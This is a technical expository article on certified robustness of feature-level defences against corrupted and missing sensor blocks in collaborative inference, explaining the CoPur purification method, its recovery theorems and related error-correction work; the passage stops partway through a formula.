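# Certified robustness of feature-level defences when inputs are corrupted and partly missing

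## What a robustness certificate promises, and how features get corrupted or lost

Researchers in certified robustness, a field of machine learning, look for proofs that a model's output will not change when someone tampers with its input. Most of this work concerns image classifiers and small changes to pixels. A smaller part concerns *features*, the vector of numbers that a model computes from raw input and uses for prediction. A feature-level defence cleans, smooths or votes over these numbers instead of using them unchanged.

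*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) divides the sensors of a smartphone and a smartwatch into ten groups, including the phone's accelerometer, the watch's accelerometer, location, audio and the time of day. Each group turns its readings into a short feature vector and sends only that vector to a server, which joins the ten vectors and predicts whether the user is sitting. If someone hijacks the watch's accelerometer and the user has switched off the microphone, the server receives nine vectors, one of which is false but not identified as such.

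Engineers call this arrangement collaborative inference. Each source of features is an *agent*, the part of the feature vector it supplies is its *block*, and the server is the *fusion centre*. Agent i turns its raw data xᵢ into a block hᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ), and the fusion centre stacks the M blocks into one vector h = [h₁; h₂; …; h_M]. The same scheme covers companies that each hold different data about the same customers.

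The hijacked accelerometer produces a *corrupted block*, which arrives like any other but holds whatever values the adversary chose. The silent microphone produces a *missing block*. The fusion centre knows where the gap is, which makes recovery much easier. If all ten agents sent identical blocks, one surviving block would be enough to restore nine missing ones. Corrupted blocks would have to stay in the minority, because the fusion centre could only rely on the value that most agents sent.

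Liu and colleagues distinguish three threats. In a distributed adversarial attack, the compromised agents all send false blocks and none is missing. In a missing-feature attack, they all send nothing, which has the same effect as a broken sensor or a user who denies access to the microphone. A combined attack has q corrupted and m missing blocks, where q + m may not exceed a fixed fraction of the M agents. The attacks happen only when the system makes predictions, because the owner of the fusion centre also owns the sensors and can guard them during training.

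### Threat sets

A proof must specify the *threat set*, the exact set of corruptions the adversary may make. For images, this is usually a ball, meaning all inputs x whose distance ‖x − x₀‖ from the original x₀ is less than some ε. The distance is most often measured by the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Both balls let the adversary change every number in the input, as long as the changes stay small.

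Modelling a hijacked sensor requires a different threat set, based on the ℓ0 "norm", which counts how many numbers have changed, regardless of by how much. Its block version counts changed blocks, so the *block-sparse* threat set contains every vector that differs from h in at most q of the M blocks, however large the difference.

Take four agents that send two numbers each, and let the clean vector be

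h = (0.6, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, −0.4 | 0.7, 0.3).

Its ℓ2 length is about 1.22. An adversary who adds 0.1 to all eight numbers changes all four blocks and moves the vector by 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.28 in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose instead that the adversary controls only the fourth agent, flips the sign of its block and multiplies it by 20, giving (−14, −6). This changes only one block but moves the vector by about 16.0 in the ℓ2 norm and 14.7 in the ℓ∞ norm. Liu and colleagues devised this "feature-flipping" attack for their tests, and it requires no knowledge of the model or of the other agents' features.

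If no clean vector is longer than h, an ℓ2 certificate with a radius a little above 16 would prevent the classifier from distinguishing sitting from walking. Any two clean vectors would be at most about 2.44 apart, so the certified ball around h would contain all of them, and the classifier would have to give them all the same answer. Even that radius would not cover every corruption, since the adversary could multiply by 2,000. Conversely, a proof that covers arbitrary changes to one block does not cover an adversary who adds 0.1 everywhere. Missing blocks fit an ℓ2 ball worst of all, because there is no received value from which to measure a distance.

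### Certificates, and two ways of counting accuracy

A *certificate* is a proof that a model's output stays the same, or within stated bounds, for every corruption in a specified threat set. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, treats certification as an algorithm that takes a model, a threat set of size r and a property to check, and may return "true" only if the property holds for every member of the set.

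To certify a classifier's answer, we find the smallest value of f_y(x) − f_z(x) over the threat set, where f_y(x) is the model's score for the correct class y and f_z(x) is its score for another class z. If that value is positive for every z, no corruption in the set can change the answer. The exact minimum is very hard to compute for neural networks (the problem is NP-complete), as Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in their survey, *SoK*, so most methods compute a lower bound instead. A lower bound that is positive for every z still proves that the answer cannot change, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the input may be fragile or the bound may be too loose.

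Some certificates are deterministic, while others rely on random sampling and hold with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 99.9%. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still divides the methods this way.

The *certified radius* is the largest perturbation size for which a certificate holds at a given input. *Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, was about 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best noise level for each radius. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels to one pixel, or of 8 levels to a thousand pixels. Certifying larger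 radii also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under the particular attacks that somebody tried. It is a measurement, and the name misleads a little. For one model and one threat set, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy.

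Loose proofs lower certified accuracy, and weak attacks raise the robust accuracy measured under attack. *CoPur* contains theorems, but its experimental results are all robust accuracies.

### Why passing the known attacks is not a proof

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was poor, and the test alone doesn't show which. The history of the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how much a poor attack can overstate robustness. This image classifier makes predictions from several of its internal layers, at several noisy image resolutions. It combines these predictions by taking the third-highest normalised score for each class, so that one or two misled layers should not decide the outcome.

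In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its public code. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, it had a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The threat set was the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to eight brightness levels.

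The team suspected that the noise and the voting rule merely hid the gradients, the slopes that an attack program follows to find a damaging change. So they replaced the voting rule with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tested the resulting images on the original. Robust accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and longer searches with a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%, about what guessing would achieve. The defence and the permitted change were the same in every test. Any valid certified accuracy for this threat set therefore could not have exceeded 11.3%, regardless of the AutoAttack result.

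The test used only 100 images, but a sample that small is unlikely to explain a fall of fifty points. A more useful lesson is that attack results need checking too, because the first version of the attack had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's designers found the bug.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises how defences have fared against attacks. *Adaptive attacks*, which are designed for a specific defence, defeated seven of nine defences from one machine learning conference in 2018, and later all thirteen that another team examined from 2018 to 2020. Defences that clean the input have fared no better. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of the evaluation code for such a defence, which a leading security conference had accepted, and reduced its robust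 accuracy to 0%. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, has held up well, a notable exception among defences without theoretical guarantees. That is good evidence in its favour, but it comes only from attacks that people have thought of.

Defences that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to remove noise from the input have disappointed in two ways. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that an initial estimate of 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 45.83% when another team re-examined the evaluation. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard purifiers of this type under an attack that is not limited to small ℓp balls and makes smooth changes that resemble natural image content. A certificate protects against better searches within the threat set, including ones nobody has invented yet, but not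 against an adversary who leaves that set.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Some robustness proofs apply to one trained model and one input. Such a proof, called a *per-input certificate*, gives a number, such as a radius of 0.5 or a tolerance of two corrupted blocks, that anyone with the model can recompute. Randomised smoothing, interval bounds and voting over subsets of features all produce per-input certificates.

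A *recovery theorem* states that if the data satisfy some condition, the method finds the true features. *CoPur* proves theorems of this kind. They rely on an autoencoder, a network trained to compress clean feature vectors and rebuild them, and treat its possible outputs as the possible clean vectors. If some blocks are missing, none is corrupted, and the autoencoder reproduces the true vector exactly, the condition is that no two possible clean vectors agree on every block that arrived. This condition is necessary because a fusion centre that has lost the microphone's block cannot distinguish two vectors that differ only in that block. Corruption requires a stricter condition, but the theorem involves no radius, and the false values may be arbitrarily large. Someone must establish that the condition holds for all pairs of possible clean vectors before the guarantee applies to a real system.

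Other theorems describe a training process. They assume that inputs follow a stated distribution and that the network has a stated form, then derive what kind of network training will produce. These results can explain why a method such as adversarial training works, but they do not certify a particular network trained on sensor readings, because real readings may not follow the assumed distribution.

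### When a stable prediction is wrong

A robustness certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, but it does not show whether the current answer is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a constant classifier. A classifier that answers "sitting" to every input, for example, is perfectly stable. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured on test inputs with known labels, which a fusion centre in daily use does not have.

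A classifier may also certify an input that an adversary has already altered. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents altered images that certified classifiers mislabelled but still certified with large radii. The alterations were large in norm but hard to notice. The certificates were mathematically valid because the predicted label stayed the same within the certified radius around each altered image.

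A model can be wrong because its prediction is stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that alters an image of a handwritten digit so that people read it as a different digit, but the model's prediction does not change. The attack could reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained and certified models to the level of random guessing, because training for stability had made these models insensitive to changes that alter the correct answer.

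Cullen and colleagues conclude that present certificates may amount to security theatre. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends them, arguing that resistance to small perturbations is a minimal requirement in security-critical uses and that certification ends the cycle of attack and repair. This defence is persuasive where the threat set is realistic. Suppose the fusion centre knows that the adversary moved the feature vector by less than ε, and the certified radius at the *received* vector is at least ε. Then the clean vector lies inside the certified ball, so the model would have made the same prediction without the attack, though that prediction may still be wrong. This guarantee requires a known bound ε, and there is none when a hijacked sensor can send arbitrary values. In that case, the fusion centre must instead assume that only a few of the blocks are false.

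## CoPur: recovering the clean features from corrupted and missing blocks

A fusion centre can rebuild false and missing blocks only if the honest blocks carry enough information about them. For example, a phone in someone's pocket and a watch on their wrist both move when they walk, so the phone's readings limit what the watch's true readings could have been. CoPur, which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, assumes this redundancy and also assumes that only a few blocks are false. In a search called *feature purification*, the fusion centre looks for a complete feature vector that resembles clean data and differs as little as possible from the received blocks. It then makes its prediction from that vector.

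### The method step by step

The fusion centre first fits an autoencoder to feature vectors from training, when nobody is attacking. The encoder E turns a vector into a shorter code, and the decoder D rebuilds the vector from that code. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, each of the ten agents in the smartphone experiment sends 32 numbers, so the full vector has 320, while the code has 150. The decoder's outputs therefore form a set of at most 150 dimensions within the 320-dimensional space. This set, the decoder's *range*, represents the set of possible clean vectors.

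The autoencoder reconstructs a vector l as R(l) = D(E(l)), which equals l if the reconstruction is perfect. The fusion centre trains its classifier on reconstructions rather than the original vectors, so that the classifier receives the same kind of input in training and in use.

At prediction time, let Ω be the set of blocks that arrived. Each of them is the sum of a clean part and a corruption,

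hᵢ = l*ᵢ + eᵢ for every i in Ω,

where l* is the true clean vector and eᵢ is zero for every honest agent. The corruption e is block-sparse, with at most q nonzero blocks. The fusion centre knows neither l* nor e. An obvious way to separate them is to look for the possible clean vector that contradicts the fewest agents:

minimise the number of blocks i in Ω with lᵢ ≠ hᵢ, subject to R(l) = l.

Missing blocks need no separate treatment. The unknown vector l always has all M blocks, and the constraint applies to all of them. The count includes only the blocks that arrived, so the constraint alone fills in the missing ones.

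Unfortunately this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Liu and colleagues replace the count with a sum of distances:

minimise Σ_Ω ‖lᵢ − hᵢ‖, subject to R(l) = l.

Here Σ_Ω is the sum over the blocks that arrived and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The method's resistance to large corruptions depends on adding these lengths without squaring them.

A real autoencoder will not reproduce l* perfectly. Suppose its errors on the true vector, added over all M blocks, come to at most δ. The constraint R(l) = l would then exclude the right answer, so CoPur loosens it:

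minimise Σ_Ω ‖lᵢ − hᵢ‖, subject to Σ_all ‖R(l)ᵢ − lᵢ‖ ≤ δ.

The implementation solves this in two stages. It first searches the decoder's range by gradient descent, reducing Σ_Ω ‖R(l)ᵢ − hᵢ‖ until the gradient is small or 100 steps have passed. This gives a good starting point because, for any l that meets the constraint, replacing l by R(l) changes the sum by at most δ. The second stage lets l move slightly off the range. It turns the constraint into a penalty, in the manner of Lagrange multipliers, and minimises

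Σ_Ω ‖lᵢ − hᵢ‖ + τ Σ_all ‖R(l)ᵢ − lᵢ‖

with τ set to 1000. Ten steps were enough in the experiments. If l̂ is the vector that comes out, the classifier receives R(l̂). One prediction takes a few seconds.

### Why projecting onto the clean set fails

It would be simpler to replace the received vector with the nearest possible clean one, and several earlier defences for images did roughly this. Suppose the possible clean vectors form a linear subspace, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto it, the operation that moves every vector to the closest point of the subspace. The true vector already lies there, so Pl* = l*, and

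Ph = P(l* + e) = l* + Pe.

The error is Pe, the part of the attack that lies along the subspace, so doubling the attack doubles the error. The error is zero only if the attack is perpendicular to the subspace, and the adversary has no reason to choose such an attack.

If three agents all hold the number 2 but one of them sends 100, the received vector is (2, 2, 100). The possible clean vectors have the form (x, x, x). Projecting the received vector onto this line gives the mean, 34.67, in every entry. If the false agent had sent a million, the mean would have been about 333,335. Minimising the summed distances |x − 2| + |x − 2| + |x − 100| gives the median, which is 2. The sum is 98 at x = 2 and about 131 at the mean. The median stays at 2 no matter what the third agent sends.

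Liu and colleagues designed their feature-flipping attack with projection in mind. An agent that multiplies its own block by −20 adds the corruption eᵢ = −21 l*ᵢ, which always has a component along the true vector. If l* lies in the subspace, the error after projection is at least

21 ‖l*ᵢ‖² / ‖l*‖.

For the previous section's four-agent vector, whose fourth block is (0.7, 0.3), this is 21 × 0.58 / 1.22, or about 10, which is roughly eight times the length of the clean vector.

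This argument covers only linear subspaces. The "manifold projection" baseline that CoPur was compared with passes the received vector through the autoencoder once and returns R(h). If the autoencoder is nonlinear, R(h) need not be the nearest possible clean vector, so its error may grow faster or slower than Pe.

Another option is to train a network to turn corrupted vectors directly into clean ones. Liu and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the network would have to learn to handle every combination of corrupted agents, with false values of any size. The earlier purifier network they discuss learned only from small perturbations.

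Minimising summed distances can fail to give a single answer when an agent's value is missing. If the second of the three agents sends nothing, the fusion centre receives only 2 from the first and 100 from the third. Then |x − 2| + |x − 100| equals 98 for every x from 2 to 100, so no single x minimises it. Counting contradictions doesn't help, since x = 2 and x = 100 each contradict one agent. The fusion centre would receive the same values whether the honest agents hold 2 and the third is false, or the honest agents hold 100 and the first is false, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases.

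### Exact recovery

Theorem 1 is the previous section's result for missing blocks alone. If R(l*) = l*, every block that arrived is uncorrupted, and no two different vectors in the decoder's range agree on all of those blocks, then l* is the only solution of both the count problem and the distance problem. The proof is that both objectives are zero at l*, while any other permitted vector differs from l* on some block that arrived, which makes both objectives positive.

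Theorem 2 adds corruption. It keeps the assumption that R(l*) = l*, allows at most q of the blocks that arrived to be false, and requires q to be less than half of |Ω|, the number that arrived. It also needs a stronger recovery condition. Take any two different vectors in the decoder's range and call their difference v. Divide the blocks that arrived into a group T of exactly q blocks and a group S of all the others. For every such pair and every such division, it must be true that

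Σ_S ‖vᵢ‖ > Σ_T ‖vᵢ‖.

Any q blocks must together hold less than half of the total difference between any two possible clean vectors. Under these assumptions, l* is again the only solution of both problems, whatever values the corrupted agents send.

The proof for the distance problem uses nothing beyond the triangle inequality. Let l′ be any other permitted vector, and let v = l* − l′. Let T be a group of q blocks that contains all the corrupted ones, and let S be the rest of Ω. On the blocks in S the received values are true, so the distance from l′ to the received block is ‖vᵢ‖. On the blocks in T the received value is l*ᵢ + eᵢ, so the distance is ‖eᵢ + vᵢ‖, which is at least ‖eᵢ‖ − ‖vᵢ‖. Adding these up gives

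Σ_Ω ‖l′ᵢ − hᵢ‖ ≥ Σ_T ‖eᵢ‖ + Σ_S ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_T ‖vᵢ‖.

The recovery condition makes the sum of the last two terms positive, so the objective at any wrong vector l′ is greater than Σ_T ‖eᵢ‖, which is the objective at the true vector l*.

The size of the attack appears in the objective value of both vectors and cancels, so the theorem can allow false values of unlimited size. With squared distances, the attack would not cancel completely, because expanding ‖eᵢ + vᵢ‖² leaves a cross term, twice the inner product of eᵢ and vᵢ, which the adversary can make arbitrarily large and negative. Projection has this defect because it minimises squared distance.

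The count problem needs a different argument. Suppose l′ differs from the received values on at most q blocks, as it must to do as well as l*. The true vector also differs from them on at most q blocks. On the remaining blocks, at least |Ω| − 2q of them, both vectors equal the received values and therefore each other. Their difference is thus confined to two groups of q blocks. Applying the recovery condition with the first group as T shows that more of the difference lies in the second group, and applying it with the second group as T shows the opposite. This is a contradiction, so no such l′ exists.

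The condition must hold for every choice of T because the fusion centre does not know which agents are corrupted. Liu and colleagues point out that, for a particular attack, the distance problem gives the right answer if the inequality holds for the blocks the adversary controls. An attack can therefore fail even when the condition does not hold for every T.

### Half the blocks, and differences that sit in one block

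The limit of half applies to any recovery method, not just CoPur. Candes and Tao (2004) explain why in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, using a construction that also applies here. Suppose half of the received blocks are copied from one possible clean vector and half from another. Either vector could be the true one, with the other half of the blocks corrupted, and the fusion centre has no basis for choosing between them.

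If two clean vectors differ in only a few blocks, the limit is much lower, because an adversary needs to control only half of the blocks in which they differ. No method can therefore be sure of recovering the clean vector unless every two possible clean vectors differ in more than 2q of the blocks that arrived. If two of them differ in a single block, recovery can fail even at q = 1. For example, if a person in a quiet room and a person in a noisy one produce the same features except for audio, a hijacked microphone can turn either vector into the other, and the result looks clean.

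In that example the fusion centre would still predict "sitting" correctly. The condition in the recovery theorems is harder to meet than a condition for correct prediction alone would be, because it must ensure that every feature is recovered, including those that don't affect the label.

The distance problem also needs stronger conditions than the count problem to recover the true vector. Suppose there are five agents and only two possible clean vectors, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 1, 1, 1, 1). The first is true, and the adversary makes the first agent send 10. Counting gives the right answer, because the true vector contradicts one agent and the other contradicts four. But the summed distance is 10 for the true vector and only 4 for the wrong one. Although the two vectors differ in every block, most of the difference is in one block, a pattern Liu and colleagues call "spiky". The example does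 not contradict the theorem, whose recovery condition excludes this pair because 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is less than 10. The stronger requirement comes from replacing an intractable problem with one that gradient descent can attempt.

Counting dimensions shows how much compression the condition needs. With the sizes from the smartphone experiment, the outputs of a linear decoder would fill 150 dimensions of a 320-dimensional space. Requiring an output to be zero on four blocks imposes 4 × 32 = 128 equations, which leaves at least 22 dimensions. Some pairs of outputs therefore agree on those four blocks and differ in at most six. With three corrupted agents, the condition fails because the three blocks that differ most hold at least half of such a difference. A linear decoder of this size could therefore satisfy Theorem 2 for at most two corrupted agents out of ten, well short of half. CoPur's decoder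 is nonlinear, but its activation function makes it piecewise linear, so the same calculation applies to neighbouring outputs wherever the decoder uses more than 128 of its 150 dimensions.

### When the autoencoder is imperfect

Theorems 3 and 4 replace R(l*) = l* with the weaker assumption that the reconstruction errors on the true vector add up to at most δ. They no longer promise the exact vector. Both conclude that

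‖R(l̂) − R(l*)‖ ≤ Δ,

where l̂ is the solution of the loosened distance problem and Δ is a number for which the recovery condition holds.

In Theorem 3 some blocks are missing and the others are true. For any two vectors in the decoder's range that are more than Δ apart, the differences on the blocks that arrived must add up to more than 2δ:

Σ_Ω ‖vᵢ‖ > 2δ whenever ‖v‖ > Δ.

In Theorem 4 up to q of the blocks that arrived may also be false. The condition must now hold for every division of Ω into q blocks, T, and the rest, S:

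Σ_S ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_T ‖vᵢ‖ > 2δ whenever ‖v‖ > Δ.

Compared with Theorem 2, this condition exempts pairs of clean vectors that lie close together but requires a margin of 2δ for all other pairs. Neither theorem gives a value for Δ, so someone has to find one for which the trained decoder satisfies the condition. If the decoder satisfies it only for a very large Δ, the guarantee is useless.

The margin is 2δ because the autoencoder's error enters twice. Let l′ be any permitted vector, and let v now be the difference between the reconstructions, R(l*) − R(l′). Then on the blocks that arrived

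h − l′ = e + [l* − R(l*)] + v + [R(l′) − l′].

The first bracket is the autoencoder's error on the true vector, and the second is the error that the loosened constraint permits for l′. Each adds up to at most δ. The triangle inequality, applied as in Theorem 2, gives

Σ_Ω ‖l′ᵢ − hᵢ‖ ≥ Σ_Ω ‖l*ᵢ − hᵢ‖ + Σ_S ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_T ‖vᵢ‖ − 2δ.

If v is longer than Δ, the last three terms sum to a positive number, so the objective is larger at l′ than at l*. Since l* is a permitted vector, l′ cannot be the minimizer. The minimizer's reconstruction must therefore lie within Δ of R(l*).

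The theorem measures the distance to R(l*) rather than to l*. Theorem 5, in the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, supplies a reason. If every block arrives and none is corrupted, the loosened problem returns l* exactly, even when the autoencoder is imperfect, because l* meets the constraint and makes the objective zero. The classifier then receives R(l*). So Δ bounds the difference between what the classifier receives under attack and what it would have received without one. The distance from R(l̂) to l* itself is at most Δ + δ.

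A small Δ does not guarantee the same prediction. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with class probabilities. With illustrative numbers, the vectors (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart, but their most probable classes differ. Liu and colleagues therefore propose following purification with a smoothed classifier, whose prediction provably stays the same within a distance of Δ.

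These theorems all concern exact solutions, which CoPur's algorithm may not find. The sum of distances is convex and would be easy to minimise on its own, but the autoencoder constraint is nonlinear, so gradient descent may settle at a local minimum that isn't global. If the search stops at a permitted vector whose objective exceeds the minimum by ε, the proof of Theorem 4 still works with 2δ + ε in place of 2δ. However, we can't determine ε from the result. The objective at the true vector is the total size of the corruption, so a high final value may be due to a failed search or a large attack.

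Another gap between the theorems and the method is that the theorems cover the constrained problem, while the second stage uses a penalty. Applying the same inequalities to the penalised sum gives a bound of (1 + τ)δ instead of 2δ, which is 1001δ at the experimental setting of τ = 1000. That worst case may be far too pessimistic, but the published theorems do not exclude it.

Dhasade and colleagues criticise CoPur on related grounds. They write that purification alone is vulnerable to stronger attacks and very sensitive to the magnitude of its inputs, because it works on unbounded scores. Theorem 2 implies that magnitude should not matter, so if they are right, the problem is in the search or the recovery condition, not in the proof. In their own approach, every agent sends a vector of class probabilities, which cannot contain a value such as 100. This limits the adversary before any defence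 begins. It also requires every agent to classify on its own, which a light sensor or a clock can hardly do.

### Ten agents with identical features

Liu and colleagues say that when the agents are identical, q can approach half of the blocks that arrived. They do not compute Δ for this case, but a formula follows from Theorem 4 in a few lines.

Suppose that every vector in the decoder's range consists of M identical blocks. The difference v between two of them also has identical blocks, each of some length a, so its total length is ‖v‖ = a√M. With m blocks missing, M − m arrive. Any group T of q blocks contributes qa and the rest contribute (M − m − q)a, so the recovery condition becomes

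(M − m − 2q) a > 2δ.

It must hold whenever ‖v‖ > Δ, that is, whenever a > Δ/√M. The smallest Δ for which this is true is

Δ = 2δ√M / (M − m − 2q),

provided that M − m − 2q is positive. The bounds for ten agents, as multiples of δ, are:

| Corrupted blocks, q | None missing | One missing | Two missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
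| 3 | 1.58 | 2.11 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 6.32 | no bound |

A corrupted block does as much harm as two missing ones, because it removes a true value and adds a false one that another true value has to offset. The bound rises slowly at first and then steeply. With one block missing, going from two corrupted agents to four multiplies it by five. One more missing block removes the guarantee, since four honest agents then face four corrupted ones. The three agents that held the number 2 lost the guarantee in the same way. With M = 3 and q = 1, the bound is about 3.46δ when every block arrives, but the denominator is zero when one is missing.

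Real agents will usually do worse than identical ones. When no block is missing, a difference of a given length passes the test most easily if it is spread evenly over all the blocks, so no other decoder with the same M, q and δ can have a smaller Δ under Theorem 4. CoPur is also least needed when the agents are identical, because a fusion centre could take the median of what they send.

### Where the method comes from

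CoPur's distance problem comes from work on correcting errors in transmitted messages. In Candes and Tao's setting, a sender uses a known matrix A to encode a message f as a longer vector Af, which arrives as y = Af + e, where e contains arbitrary errors in a few entries. Finding the message that leaves the fewest errors is NP-hard, as is the corresponding problem in CoPur. Candes and Tao instead minimise the sum of the absolute errors, Σ |yᵢ − (Ag)ᵢ|, over all messages g. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Candes and Tao prove that its solution is exactly f if A meets a certain condition and the errors are few enough.

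Candes and Tao's proof covers far fewer errors than their method can correct. For a random matrix that doubles the length of the message, the theorem covers errors in about 0.02% of the entries, while in numerical experiments recovery succeeded with up to about 17%. For a matrix that quadruples the length, the figures are about 0.04% and 34%. Candes and Tao call their bounds overly pessimistic. *CoPur* has a similar gap, although its theorems rely on an unverified condition instead of specifying a small fraction of errors.

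*Highly robust error correction by convex programming* extends the linear method to messages with small noise in every entry as well as large errors in a few. This corresponds to Theorem 4, where the autoencoder's error δ takes the place of the small noise. In both cases, recovery is exact if the small errors are zero.

The other ancestor replaces the matrix with a neural network. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, reconstruct a vector x* from a small number of measurements y = Ax* + η, where η is noise. They assume that x* lies near the range of a generator G, a network that turns short codes into realistic data, and search for the code z whose output G(z) best fits the measurements. Their theorem also rests on differences between pairs of outputs. Any two outputs x₁ and x₂ that are far apart must give clearly different measurements:

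‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − s,

for some positive γ and a small allowance s.

This resembles CoPur's condition, but Bora and colleagues can prove that theirs holds with high probability. They choose A at random and show that a random matrix with enough rows is likely to satisfy the inequality for a large class of networks, whatever the weights. A fusion centre has to use whichever blocks arrive, and nobody mixes the agents' features at random before the adversary can corrupt them. So CoPur has to assume that the data satisfy its condition, because it can't ensure this by designing the measurements, as compressed sensing does.

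The error bound of Bora and colleagues is, for networks with the common ReLU activation,

‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 × (distance from x* to the range of G) + 3‖η‖ + 2ε,

where ẑ is the code that the search returns and ε allows for a search that stops short of the minimum. CoPur's theorems have no such term. The middle term also shows why this result could not protect a fusion centre, since it grows with the noise and a hijacked agent can make the noise as large as it likes.

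Yi, Le and colleagues (2018) combine the two lines of work in *Outlier Detection using Generative Models with Theoretical Performance Guarantees*. They keep the generator but allow arbitrary errors in a few measurements, and relax the count of errors to the sum of their absolute values, much as CoPur does. For generators with random weights, they prove that minimising the count recovers the true signal with high probability. *Robust Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2020) also handles outliers, and its bound includes a term for imperfect minimisation. Unlike the method of Yi and colleagues, CoPur groups the errors by agent, allows whole blocks to be missing, and covers an autoencoder that only approximates the clean data.

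*Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2018) also uses a split into a network's output and a sparse remainder, but it treats the remainder as details of the true signal that the generator cannot produce, whereas CoPur treats it as corruption. An uncompromised sensor that records something absent from the training data could therefore look compromised, and purification would replace its reading with a more ordinary value. CoPur's theorems exclude this case by assuming that the reconstruction error on the true vector is at most δ.

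Block-sparse recovery can also work against small attacks that change every number in an input. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) write an attacked image as the sum of a clean image and an attack. They express the clean image as a combination of training images, with one block per class, and the attack as a combination of attacks computed for those training images, with one block for each pairing of class and attack type. Minimising the sum of the block lengths identifies both the class of the image and the type of attack.

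They prove that this succeeds if and only if the best explanation from the correct blocks always has a lower objective value than the best one from the wrong blocks. Two further theorems give sufficient conditions in terms of angles. Roughly, it is enough for the correct examples to cover their own subspace densely and for all other examples to point in sufficiently different directions. In tests on photographs of 38 people's faces, an undefended network averaged 24.3% accuracy under three kinds of attack, while the block-sparse classifier averaged 96.3%. It correctly identified the type of attack in 55.7% of cases.

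In these theorems, Thaker and colleagues assume that the attack resembles a combination of attacks already in their collection, which CoPur does not assume. They justify this assumption for small, gradient-based perturbations of ReLU networks. A hijacked agent that sends arbitrary numbers would not fit that description.

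## Whether CoPur's conditions can be checked, and how it did in tests

CoPur's recovery theorems apply to a trained system only if every difference between two possible clean vectors is spread widely enough over the agents. For exact recovery, any q of the blocks that arrived must hold less than half of the difference. A decoder has infinitely many pairs of outputs, so nobody can check this pair by pair. Liu and colleagues suggest checking a single number that depends only on the weights in the decoder's last layer.

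### The leverage constant

Suppose the decoder's last layer is linear, so that it multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix W. Any two decoder outputs then differ by a vector of the form Wz. For each such vector, we can calculate what share of its length lies outside a group T of q blocks, counting only the blocks that arrived. The *block-wise incomplete leverage constant* is the smallest share that any choice of T and z can produce:

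c = min over T and z ≠ 0 of Σ_S ‖[Wz]ᵢ‖ / Σ_Ω ‖[Wz]ᵢ‖.

Here Ω is the set of blocks that arrived, S is the part of Ω outside T, and [Wz]ᵢ is block i of Wz. The word "incomplete" refers to the missing blocks, which both sums leave out.

If c is greater than 0.5, S holds more than half of every difference v, whichever q agents the adversary controls. T then holds less than half, so Σ_S ‖vᵢ‖ > Σ_T ‖vᵢ‖, which is the condition for exact recovery.

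In an example from Liu and colleagues, all agents hold identical features and a tenth of the blocks that arrived are false. Each block then holds an equal share of every difference, so c = 0.9. For identical agents in general, c = 1 − q/|Ω|, which stays above 0.5 as long as fewer than half of the blocks that arrived are false. c is much lower for the previous section's "spiky" pair, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 1, 1, 1, 1). The block lengths of their difference add up to 14, and the first block accounts for 10 of that, so with one corrupted agent c = 4/14, or about 0.29.

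The constant would also give a value for Δ, the bound on the error of the purified features. By the definition of c, Σ_S ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_T ‖vᵢ‖ is at least (2c − 1) Σ_Ω ‖vᵢ‖. If every block arrives, the sum of the block lengths is at least ‖v‖, so the condition for approximate recovery holds with

Δ = 2δ / (2c − 1),

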